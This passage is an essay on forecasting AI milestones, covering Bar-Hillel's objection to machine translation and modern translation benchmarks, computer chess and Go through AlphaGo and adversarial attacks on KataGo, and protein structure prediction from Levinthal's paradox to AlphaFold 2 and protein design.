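The first factor is how likely e is as a piece of English, which the group estimated by counting short runs of words. The second is how likely f is as a translation of e, which they estimated from the way words match up across the two languages. Bar-Hillel had warned in 1960 against overestimating statistics, and he didn't want machines to decide anything on "purely frequential reasons", though he had cruder methods in mind, such as always printing the most frequent translation. Counting took the field much further than he expected. It did little to settle the meaning of "pen" in the example of John's toy box, because a run of three words ending in "pen" is too short to include the earlier mention of toys.

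Neural networks became the main approach from about 2014, and Google began moving its public translation service to them in 2016. A neural system turns each word into a list of numbers and learns from millions of translated sentences how to adjust those numbers to produce the right translation. In the transformer, a design from 2017, the numbers for "pen" also depend on the other words in the passage and their order, and the system learns which words matter most. This amounts to Weaver's proposal with a large N, and on its own it would still be open to Bar-Hillel's objection.

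Large language models get around the objection by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of writing on all kinds of subjects. Writers seldom say that a toy box won't fit inside a fountain pen, but they often mention toys in playpens and ink in pens, and a network that learns which things go inside which will make better predictions. Nobody has to enter the facts one by one, or write rules for inferring that eight chairs are more than five. The models get the missing information from other people's documents, whereas Weaver had looked for it in the document being translated.

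That is the usual explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. In *DLUT and GTCOM's Large Language Model Based Translation System for WMT25*, Zong, Bei and colleagues (2025) compared their own specialised translation systems with Gemma 3, a general-purpose Google model that they had not yet trained further. From English into Ukrainian, Gemma and the best specialised system were nearly level on a measure that counts matching words (27.2 and 26.2), but Gemma led by 80.3 to 67.6 on a measure designed to compare meaning. Gemma also led on the second measure in three of the other four language pairs, though by much less. Zong and colleagues suggest that world knowledge explains the pattern. They didn't test that, and Gemma differs from the specialised systems in other ways, including the kind and amount of text it was trained on.

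Bar-Hillel's 1953 requirements have held up better than his 1960 demonstration. He had said that machine translation would require trillions of bits of storage, or learning, or both. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that competed in a translation contest in 2025, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or about 5.4 trillion bits at eight bits each. But learning can save a lot of storage. One of the best small systems in the same contest had 7 billion parameters, or about a tenth of a trillion bits at sixteen bits each.

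### Testing for the pen

A machine that gets Bar-Hillel's own sentence right today proves little, because people have been quoting and explaining it since 1960 and their explanations are in the training text. He also ruled out in advance any arbitrary fix "whose futility would show itself in the next example". A fair test therefore needs many new sentences.

*The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tests machine translation on 1,200 handwritten items. Each has a source sentence and two translations, and only common sense shows which translation is right. Some items contain a word with two meanings, like "pen", and others a sentence with two possible structures. Neural translation systems preferred the right version 60.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and reasoned consistently in only 31% of cases. General language models such as GPT-2 scored below 72% when judging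 the translations. These results show that the obstacle largely remained sixty years later, but all the systems date from 2020 or earlier, so the results are not evidence about current models.

In 2016, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, began collecting simple sentences that defeat translation programs, and he has updated his list many times. The 2023 version, *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2023), covers five programs he tried on March 5, 2023, and Bing Chat, presumably running on GPT-4, which he tried on March 25. Several of the sentences pose the same kind of problem as the pen example.

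| Sentence | What the translator must decide | Programs that got it right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working" (into French) | Did he down tools or break down? | Google Translate, DeepL, Bing Chat |
| The same, with several mechanics, a clock and a dishwasher | The same | Bing Chat |
| "The soup is hot because it contains jalapenos" (into Spanish) | Spicy, or high in temperature? | DeepL |
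| Henry sits between Marie and the stage, which blocks someone's view (from French) | His view or hers? | None of the five tested |

The last one resembles a Winograd schema, a puzzle that takes everyday knowledge to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Bing Chat got at least half of the 20 sentences and variants wrong, but that figure isn't a general error rate, because Davis chose sentences that leading programs fail on. He warns readers not to treat the list as a benchmark. It is more useful as a record of how the programs changed. Davis notes that they had improved steadily since 2016, though the best ones still mistranslated many "easy" sentences.

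### Against human translators

Bar-Hillel's target was the average qualified translator, and the closest thing to a regular test of that is the contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In November 2024 its organisers still put "MT is Not Solved Yet" in the title of their report. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared machine translations with professional agencies' translations of the same documents. In most language pairs, human judges marked the errors in each passage and then scored it out of 100. The human translation was in the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, and it finished in the fourth group for translation into Serbian. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other machines in 14 pairs.

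Translations from commercial agencies fairly represent average qualified work, and the organisers deliberately picked difficult documents, so this is good evidence that machine translation had reached the target for some languages. But the judges were not very consistent. When several scored the same Chinese translations, their scores correlated at only 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Translation quality also varies enormously by language. The human translation into Icelandic beat the best machine translation by 20 points. The best machine translation into Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, averaged 11.5 out of 100, compared with 90.9 for the best into Ukrainian. Missing world knowledge, Bar-Hillel's obstacle, can't be the main reason, since a model that can use the fact that playpens are bigger than toy boxes can use it whatever language it is translating into. More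 likely, the models were trained on too little written Maasai.

For the next contest, WMT (2026) planned to add instructions about such things as tone and terminology, and to have judges compare translations of speech with the original video. Cohere, a company that makes language models, regards this test as much harder than an older one from 2024, which it describes in *North Small Translate* (2026) as mostly "solved" by the leading systems. Humans came out ahead again on the new test. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) analysed the judges' scores in *In the Blind* and found that human translation from scratch ranked first of 44 entries, whichever way they averaged the scores. The ranking is rough because the judges scored different entries on different passages. Part of the human lead may also come from hearing the speech more accurately rather than translating it better, because the machines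 received transcripts with speech-recognition errors.

An automatic judge would have given a different result. The language model used as a judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave human translation from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Claims that machines far outperform human translators deserve extra scrutiny if a machine scored the translations.

### Dating the fall

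March 2023 is the best date for when machines overcame the obstacle, 63 years after the demonstration of 1960. In 2020, translation systems did little better than guessing when they needed common sense. By March 2023, a general-purpose model could handle the mechanics in every variation that Davis tried, though nobody had programmed it for mechanics or clocks. The universal encyclopedia counts as bypassed, because nobody ever built one for the purpose, yet machines can now use knowledge of the world to choose the right sense of a word.

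There are reasonable arguments for both an earlier and a later date. Google Translate and DeepL also handled the simplest version of the mechanic sentence, and they may have managed similar ones for years. Microsoft announced in March 2018 that it had matched human translators on Chinese news, though its judges scored sentences one at a time, which hides mistakes that depend on context. A stricter reader could object that the model that got the mechanic sentence right also got the temperature of the soup wrong, and could insist on waiting for the WMT results of November 2025. The standing time could therefore be anywhere from 58 to 65 years, and progress was slow whichever date is used.

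The target was reached soon afterward for some languages, by November 2025 at the latest, but it still hasn't been reached for others. Bar-Hillel set no deadline, but he would have been a much better guide than Reifler for anyone planning a budget in 1960. Bar-Hillel was wrong about what was "imaginable", but that mistake didn't matter for more than half a century.

### What became of the translators

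Machines have not replaced translators outright, even in machine translation contests. WMT still pays professionals to translate and to judge. For 2026 the organisers encouraged translators to start from machine output and correct it, a partnership Bar-Hillel recommended in 1953. They planned to have no human version in many language pairs. The contests can't show how many translators have lost work elsewhere, and Bar-Hillel's 1971 remark suggests why. A customer who only wants the gist of a document may have stopped paying for a translator long before machines were as good as one.

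Bar-Hillel also worried that fluent machine translations would mislead readers. He argued that errors in clumsy text are easy to spot, but a fluent mistranslation gives the reader few cues that anything is wrong. The 2026 scores from Kanojia and colleagues hint at this problem. Judges marked fewer errors per passage in machine drafts corrected by a human than in human translations from scratch (0.81 against 1.22), but slightly more major errors (0.36 against 0.30). The gap in major errors is small and the two sets cover different passages, so it may be chance. It would also be expected if post-editors tidy the wording but sometimes miss a plausible mistake.

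## Chess and Go: obstacles tied to one method of play

Any translation program has to choose the right meaning of "pen", however it works. But most of the obstacles people named for Go applied to one way of writing the program, and the program that won was written another way. Chess came first, and the dispute there was mainly about how long success would take.

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer program would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1965, two years before Simon's deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess". Amateur-level play was a valid prerequisite, since a program that can't beat amateurs can't be champion.

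A program overcame this obstacle almost at once. Richard Greenblatt, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, entered his program Mac Hack Six in a local tournament in February 1967. It drew one of its five games and lost the other four, which gave it a rating near the bottom of the amateur scale. That same year the AI researcher Seymour Papert invited Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost in 37 moves. Van den Herik (2018) reports in *Computer chess* that Papert said this showed only that Dreyfus was not good at chess. That's fair, but the program was still playing amateur chess if it could beat a weak amateur.

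The championship took another thirty years. On May 11, 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Simon had predicted it would take ten years, and it took forty. Dreyfus was right that Simon would miss his deadline, but anyone who took his remark to mean that competent chess was far off was soon wrong. The obstacle he named had a standing time of two years, which counts as quick, and overcoming it gave very little indication of how much work remained.

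### How chess became predictable

Many early chess programmers wanted their programs to examine only the moves that made sense to a human player. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that this approach never got beyond the level of a keen club player. In the late 1970s programmers switched to brute force, in which the program lists every legal move, every reply and so on to a fixed depth, then grades the resulting positions with a simple formula. Deep Blue graded about 200 million positions a second, though Hsu thought its grade for any one of them was probably no better than a middling amateur's.

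Brute force also made progress regular. Each extra ply of search (one move by one player) added 200 to 300 rating points, enough to win about four games in five against the shallower version. Faster computers could search deeper, so a forecaster could extrapolate the trend in ratings. David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet £500 in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. He recalls in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he later published an article predicting that a program would first beat a reigning world champion in 1997.

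Levy also had a forecast for Go, which was about 2035.

### Two problems with Go

In Go, two players take turns placing identical stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround territory, and a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. Two features of the game kept the method used for chess from working, and George Johnson described both in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, 1997), eleven weeks after Deep Blue's win.

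One is the number of legal moves, which averages about 35 a turn in chess and about 200 in Go. With b choices at each turn, the number of ways to play the next d moves is:

b^d

There are about 4 × 10²¹ possible sequences of 14 moves in chess and 1.6 × 10³² in Go, or 40 billion times as many. Programmers can discard most of these without examining them, but Johnson calculated that a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would still need a year and a half for each move.

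The other problem is judging the positions at the end of the search. A chess program can start by adding up the pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. In Go every stone is the same, and its worth depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture the group it belongs to. A single stone can decide whether a group is safe. Hsu estimated that working this out for one group might require searching 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. A typical game may have more than ten groups in doubt at once, and whether one survives can affect its neighbours.

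David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told Johnson, "Brute-force searching is completely and utterly worthless for Go", and concluded that a program had to "play smart like a person". His own program recognised about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, and used them to cut the 200 possible moves to five or ten. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, said it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

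Fotland's remark about brute force has held up, since nobody has ever mastered Go by exhaustive search. But his conclusion doesn't follow from it, because he ruled out one of the two ways he knew to write a Go program and assumed there was no third.

### Judging a position by playing it out

The third way was Monte Carlo tree search, which transformed Go programs from about 2005. It relies on the fact that a finished game is easy to score, however hard the middle is to judge. The program therefore plays a position out to the end many times, choosing moves at random for both sides, and counts how often each side wins. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time, and those after move B only 54%, then A looks better. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, by the Go programmers Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, breaks the method into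 four steps that the program repeats:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the branches of the tree built so far until it ends.
2. From there, play random legal moves until the game is over.
3. Record the win or loss for every position along the branch, and forget the random moves.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

Step 1 needs a rule for choosing branches. The program should spend most of its time on moves that have done well, but it should sometimes try a neglected one in case its early losses were bad luck. A standard rule picks the move with the highest value of:

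w/n + c√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of games the program has tried with that move, w the number it won, N the number tried from the position as a whole, and c a constant that the programmer sets. The first term is larger for moves that have won more often. The second is large for moves with few trials and shrinks as the trials add up.

When time runs out, the program usually chooses the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest percentage of wins. A move with 7 wins in 10 looks better than one with 65,000 in 100,000, but the typical error in the first figure is about 14 percentage points and in the second about 0.15.

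This method weakened both obstacles. The program could judge positions by win rate, so it no longer needed a formula. The tree grew deep along promising lines and stayed shallow elsewhere, so the 200 moves a turn mattered much less. More computing power also became useful again. From about 2000 to 2006 it had done little for Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, but tree search could spread its sampled games over as many processors as were available.

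In August 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. Progress was slower on the full board. By 2014 the program Crazy Stone could beat a top professional only with a handicap of four extra stones on the board at the start. Random play has an obvious weakness when a group survives only if its owner finds one exact reply, because random games will usually miss that reply and count the group as dead.

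### AlphaGo

Neural networks provided the judgement that random play lacked. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a network on professional games to choose moves without search, and it won 86% of its games against GNU Go, a traditional program, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. DeepMind, an AI company Google had bought that year, combined such networks with tree search in its program AlphaGo.

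*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of network used in AlphaGo. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few moves. The team first trained it on about 30 million moves by strong human players. A value network, trained on games AlphaGo had played against itself, estimates who will win from a given position. When the search reached a new position, the value network could evaluate it immediately, and AlphaGo combined that estimate with the result of a sampled game.

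Levy had expected slow progress because strong Go players often can't explain why one position is better than another. They say it has "better shape", which a programmer can't turn into code. But AlphaGo learned from the moves themselves, so it didn't need explanations. Translation programs later learned facts about playpens in a similar way, without anyone programming them in.

In October 2015, in London, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, though Fan won two of five informal games at a faster pace. DeepMind kept the match private until late January 2016. Fotland called the leap in performance "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. Even then, he and Schaeffer expected AlphaGo to lose its next match, against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. This was a reasonable guess,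 since Fan was a 2-dan professional on a scale that goes up to 9. AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

The lack of a way to judge positions remained an obstacle for about 18 years after Johnson's article of July 1997, which counts as slow. Victory over a top player followed within weeks of the announcement. The size of the full game tree counts as bypassed, because nobody has ever searched it.

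### The forecasts against the outcome

The forecasts below are for slightly different events, from a win over a strong professional to superhuman play. The last column compares each forecast with March 2016.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piet Hut | July 1997 | Perhaps 2097 or later | 81 years too late |
| David Levy | From 1994 | About 2035 | 19 years too late |
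| Feng-hsiung Hsu | October 2007 | By 2017 | Correct |
| Bob Hearn | August 2008 | About 2040, from faster hardware alone | 24 years too late |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| Rémi Coulom | Spring 2014 | "Maybe ten years" | 8 years too late |
| Michael Bowling | Early 2015 | By 2020 at the latest | Correct |

Hsu forecast the date correctly, but his argument for it was wrong. He expected brute force to win again, on a machine that would search perhaps a trillion positions a second, and he doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part in beating the best players.

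Coulom was wrong by eight years, although he had written Crazy Stone and knew the subject as well as anyone. He gave his estimate after one of the program's handicap matches and added, "But I do not like to make predictions." The journalist who asked him wrote in a *Wired* article, excerpted in *The Mystery of Go* (2014), that ten years might be too optimistic. Lee lost less than two years later.

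Hearn's calculation in *How long until a computer beats a pro* is the most instructive because he showed his working. A program called MoGo had just beaten a strong professional with a nine-stone handicap. One of its programmers said that doubling the computation let MoGo win 63% of games against its former self. Hearn took that to be worth about half a stone, so a full stone needed four times the computation, or about four years of hardware progress. The professional thought eight stones would make a hard game, and eight stones at four years each comes to 32 years. Hearn noted that this assumed no improvement in the method. He guessed that better methods might shorten the wait by a decade, but they shortened it by more than two decades.

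### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought the feat "at least a decade away". Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disputed this shortly before the Lee match in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016). He knew of no rigorous poll of Go experts and thought such claims rested on a few hand-picked quotations. He had asked Bowling, who built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, and Bowling said five years at most. Yamashita, a Go programmer, predicted the date to within a year just by extending the trend in playing strength as of 2011.

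Handicaps allow a rough version of that exercise. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, played about evenly with strong young Taiwanese players when given an 11-stone handicap. That puts it some 14 stones behind a top professional on computer-go.info's scale. Crazy Stone was about four behind in 2014. Programs had gained about ten stones in a little over 16 years, including the gain from tree search. A straight line through the two points reaches the top professionals around 2020. AlphaGo arrived about four years before that date, and Coulom's estimate was four years after it. The trend is crude because it rests on only two points, and actual progress came in bursts.

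Hardware explains a good part of those four years. AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan Hui, while Brundage could find no other current Go program with more than about 36 ordinary ones. DeepMind had also tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. Between the smallest and largest set-ups, its rating rose from about 2200 to well over 3000 on the Elo scale, where a player with a lead of d points should score:

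1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win 76% of their games, and a player rated 800 points above, 99%. With the same design, DeepMind's Go program ranged from strong amateur to professional level depending on how many processors it had. DeepMind also put 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than had worked on earlier Go programs.

But hardware can't be the whole explanation. MoGo ran on a supercomputer in 2008 and still needed a nine-stone handicap. More processors helped AlphaGo so much because its networks made the extra computation useful, and networks were improving other programs too. A Facebook program built by one or two people gained two or three amateur grades within a few months in late 2015. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early, judging by the published record, but may not have been early at all after accounting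 for its extra hardware, data and staff. This seems right as an account of the technology, but it would have been little help to a forecaster in 2014, who could not have known that Google was about to pay for those resources.

After the Lee match, Johnson asked Hut for his reaction and reported it in a follow-up article that the Deccan Herald carried. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut replied. "It's really stunning."

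### Games as tests of intelligence

People cared about these forecasts because they saw each game as a test of general intelligence. When Simon made his prediction, chess was the leading contest of wits. Hsu recalls that after Deep Blue won, many people said his team had solved one narrow problem and pointed to Go as a better test. Johnson wrote in 1997 that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (The Kurzweil Library, 2002) reports that Fotland still expected a strong Go program to teach us more than a chess program would about making computers think like people.

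Johnson took his sentence back in 2016, saying that it "doesn't seem so true anymore". He had a reason, though the change can look like moving the goalposts. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told him that AlphaGo only recognised patterns on Go boards and couldn't play even a similar game with different rules. It also needed millions of examples, while a person seems to need only a few.

Mitchell's first point was true of the trained program but not of the method behind it. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. A closely related program, AlphaZero, learned chess the same way and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The method could learn several games, but each trained network played only one.

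A task is a good test of general intelligence only if a machine needs general intelligence to do well on it. Deep Blue won at chess without much judgement, and AlphaGo won at Go without knowing about anything else. Sceptics who consider the 2016 win at Go weak evidence that general intelligence was near should also consider machines' losses at Go in 1997 weak evidence that it was far away.

### A ring of stones

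Later research found that superhuman Go programs can lose to weak players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely on games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They rewarded it for beating KataGo rather than for playing well. The opponent used less than 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent.

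The attacker won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which KataGo failed to save in time. Deeper search helped a little, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The attack also worked against other Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Retraining KataGo against the attack didn't remove the underlying weakness.

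Wang and colleagues tested programs from 2023 and earlier, so we can't infer from their win rates how the Go programs of 2026 would do. AlphaGo's victories still count, since the target was to beat the best players at ordinary Go, but these defeats affect how to score the obstacle. In 1997 programmers were trying to get computers to recognize which groups were alive or dead, because they thought a strong program needed that ability. KataGo became far stronger than any human even though it still misjudged life and death in rings of stones.

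## Protein structure prediction: what did and did not follow once it was solved

In 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind started work on predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had been stuck on this problem for decades, partly because, as in Go, there are far too many possibilities to search. By the end of 2020 DeepMind had largely solved it. People play Go for its own sake, but they wanted to predict protein shapes in order to do other things, such as make drugs and molecular machines. Protein structure prediction is therefore a better test than Go of whether a goal is reached once an obstacle to it is removed.

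A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 main kinds. A typical chain has a few hundred of them and folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, often within seconds. What the protein does depends largely on that shape. Reading the order of the amino acids from a gene is cheap, but working out the shape in a laboratory, often by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, can take years. The prediction problem is to compute the shape from the order of the amino acids.

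### Levinthal's count

In *How to Fold Graciously* (1969), the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal gave the best-known reason for thinking protein structure prediction hopeless. He considered a protein of 150 amino acids, whose chain can rotate at 300 of its bonds. He estimated that it had 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations, which is what ten settings for each rotation would give. A real protein folds in a few seconds, enough time to try about 10⁸ configurations at most.

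If each of n amino acids can take s states, and the chain needs t seconds to try each configuration, a full search takes:

sⁿ × t

Encyclopedia.pub suggests values of s from 2 to 100, and takes a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) as the shortest possible t. For a chain of 100 amino acids, that gives:

| States per amino acid | Configurations | Time for a full search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 billion years |
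| 3 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ years |
| 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 3 × 10⁸⁰ years |
| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁸⁰ years |

Even the shortest of these is about three times the age of the universe.

This puzzle became known as Levinthal's paradox, though Levinthal offered an answer in the same talk. He thought neighbouring amino acids quickly form stable local structures, which then guide the rest of the chain. Karplus (1997) says many people took the count literally, and calls their version the "golf course" model. It treats every wrong shape as equally stable, so the chain can find the right one only by luck, like a ball on a flat course. The chain can fold much faster if shapes closer to the right one are more stable, just as a ball rolls into the hole when the ground slopes towards it.

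The slope greatly shortens the search. If each of 100 amino acids could settle into the right one of three states independently of the others, the chain would need at most 300 trials instead of 5 × 10⁴⁷. Real proteins aren't that simple, because distant parts of the chain affect each other, but they clearly don't search at random, and a program that predicts their shapes doesn't have to either.

### Proofs about the worst case

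A more formal argument came from computer science. In *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein is an NP-hard problem*, Unger and Moult (1993) proved that finding a protein chain's most stable arrangement is NP-hard in a simplified model where the chain lies on a grid. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

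Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued against sudden leaps in AI by pointing out that many real problems, including some kinds of protein folding, get disproportionately harder as they grow. He suspected that designing intelligence does too. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence level, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could build only a system at √2, or about 1.41, times their level, which is about 70% of the AI's own level.

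*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that quotes Naam at length, replies that hardness proofs usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while people often need only a good answer in ordinary cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet by 2007 someone had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. This argument weakens folding as an example, but it doesn't tell us how hard it is to design intelligence.

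Natural proteins are far from the worst case. A chain that tangles differently each time is usually useless to a cell, so natural selection tends to remove it. Levinthal doubted that a random sequence of 150 amino acids would necessarily have a unique fold. There is also no reason to think that natural processes can solve the hard cases efficiently. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) surveyed proposals for solving such problems with physical processes, from soap bubbles to protein folding, and didn't believe that any of them would work efficiently. Unger and Moult concluded from their proof that folding can't be a search for the most stable shape overall, though many proteins may happen to reach that shape.

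Evolution also provides evidence about a protein's shape. Suppose two amino acids far apart on the chain touch in the folded protein, one positively charged and the other negatively charged. If a mutation reverses one charge, the two repel each other, and a second mutation that reverses the other charge restores the attraction. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of related proteins in different species. By finding such pairs, a program can infer which parts of the chain are close together in the folded protein without simulating the folding. Levinthal's count and the hardness proofs don't take this evidence into account.

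### The slow years and the jump

In 1994, a year after publishing his proof, Moult helped start CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, so he evidently didn't see the proof as a reason to give up. Every two years the organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have found, or will soon find, but haven't released. Teams submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the real ones. Since the teams haven't seen the real structures, they can't tune their programs to fit them.

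The main score lays the predicted chain over the real one and measures how far each amino acid is from its proper place:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a small atom) of the right position, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction with 40% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 70. Moult regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

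For proteins unlike any with a known structure, the best team's typical score stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. In 2018 DeepMind's first AlphaFold program scored just under 60. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 on all the proteins tested. When the organisers announced the results on November 30, Moult said that in some sense the problem was solved.

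As with Go, a forecaster needed to know which trend to watch. Someone who had extended the line of scores in 2016 would have expected decades more work, but the best programs' precision in predicting which amino acids touch had risen from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016, and it reached 70% in 2018. Larger collections of sequences and better statistics were improving this evidence before anyone could turn it into accurate shapes.

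### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for relatives of the protein. It lines up their sequences in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position on the chain. It also looks for similar proteins whose structures are known, though it often doesn't need them.

A neural network then processes this table together with a second one, which holds its current estimate of the relative placement of every pair of positions. Information passes back and forth between the tables through 48 layers. Patterns of shared mutation in the first table suggest which pairs are close. The network uses the second table to check pairs against one another, because if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C.

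The last part of the network turns the pairs table into positions in space. The program runs its result back through the network several times to improve it, then gives each amino acid's position a score for its likely accuracy. DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 structures from a public archive that laboratories had been filling since 1971. As in translation, the program learned mostly from records that people had made for other purposes.

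The method depends on those records, and its accuracy drops considerably when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. It also does not require information about how a chain folds into its final shape, which matters for several of the things people hoped would follow.

### "We haven't even solved"

In August 2010, the biologist PZ Myers cited the unsolved folding problem in disputing the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claims about the brain. Kurzweil had argued that the brain's design is in the genome, that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that half of this describes the brain, which amounts to a million lines of code. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers objected that a brain grows through countless interactions among cells, which the genome doesn't spell out. He added, "We haven't even solved the sequence-to-protein-folding problem", and called solving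 it an essential first step.

Whether protein structure prediction was a prerequisite depends on what Kurzweil was proposing. Anyone who wanted to grow a simulated brain from a genome would need to know what the proteins do, and so probably their shapes. But Kurzweil replied that he had used the genome only to estimate how complicated the brain is, and that decoding it wasn't his method. Researchers who copy the brain by studying its cells and connections may not need to predict any protein structures. Myers accepted the clarification in a follow-up, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), but complained that Kurzweil had not explained his actual method.

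Protein structure prediction was solved ten years and three months after Myers named it as an obstacle, just too late to count as quick, and the target technology didn't follow. Myers had also predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to put an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions. He was right, and AlphaFold 2 didn't come close to doing this. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps to control cell growth. You can't tell from its shape that it boosts one group of proteins and inhibits another. Biologists learned this by changing one protein and measuring what happened to the others.

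Myers's argument still held after protein structure prediction was solved, because he had listed the harder steps beyond folding. A reader who remembered only the phrase about folding would have expected far too much in 2020.

### Design before prediction

The engineer Eric Drexler had faced a similar argument about molecular nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things to exact atomic specifications. He proposed starting with proteins because cells already use them as motors, pumps and tools. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) conceded that chemists couldn't yet predict the shape of a natural protein, an ability that "might seem requisite to the design of new proteins". He later wrote that the belief that prediction had to come first had discouraged people from trying to design proteins.

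He replied that a scientist has to explain whatever proteins nature provides, while an engineer can choose ones that are easy to understand. There are about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 amino acids. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folds predictably, that still leaves 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

He also argued that natural proteins are unusually awkward to predict. Natural selection requires a protein to fold reliably, but it gives no reward for extra stability, so harmful mutations build up until the fold is only just stable enough. The ratio of folded to unfolded molecules is:

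e^(ΔG/RT)

ΔG is the stability of the fold, and RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. At a stability of 4 kilocalories per mole, there are roughly 850 folded molecules for every unfolded one, and at 8 there are about 700,000. A cell gains very little from higher stability, but a designer can aim much higher to make sure the protein folds into the intended shape.

The record supports him. In 1987 S. P. Ho and William DeGrado reported a small protein that DeGrado's group developed into alpha-4, a bundle of four coils designed from scratch. Drexler noted in 1988 that alpha-4 had a stability of 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for natural proteins of similar size. The Los Angeles Times (1989) called DeGrado's proteins crude but effective and said the work lacked a solid theoretical foundation. So protein design had begun 33 years before AlphaFold 2 solved structure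 prediction.

Progress after that was slower. The first designed globular protein with a fold not seen in nature, Top7, came in 2003, according to Foresight Institute's *From de novo protein design to molecular machine systems*. A year earlier, *Protein Design is NP-hard* (Pierce and Winfree, 2002) had shown that the design problem, too, is intractable in the worst case. Work continued, and in 2012 David Baker's laboratory, which had also made Top7, published rules for designing stable proteins and used them to make five that folded as intended, according to Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology milestone*.

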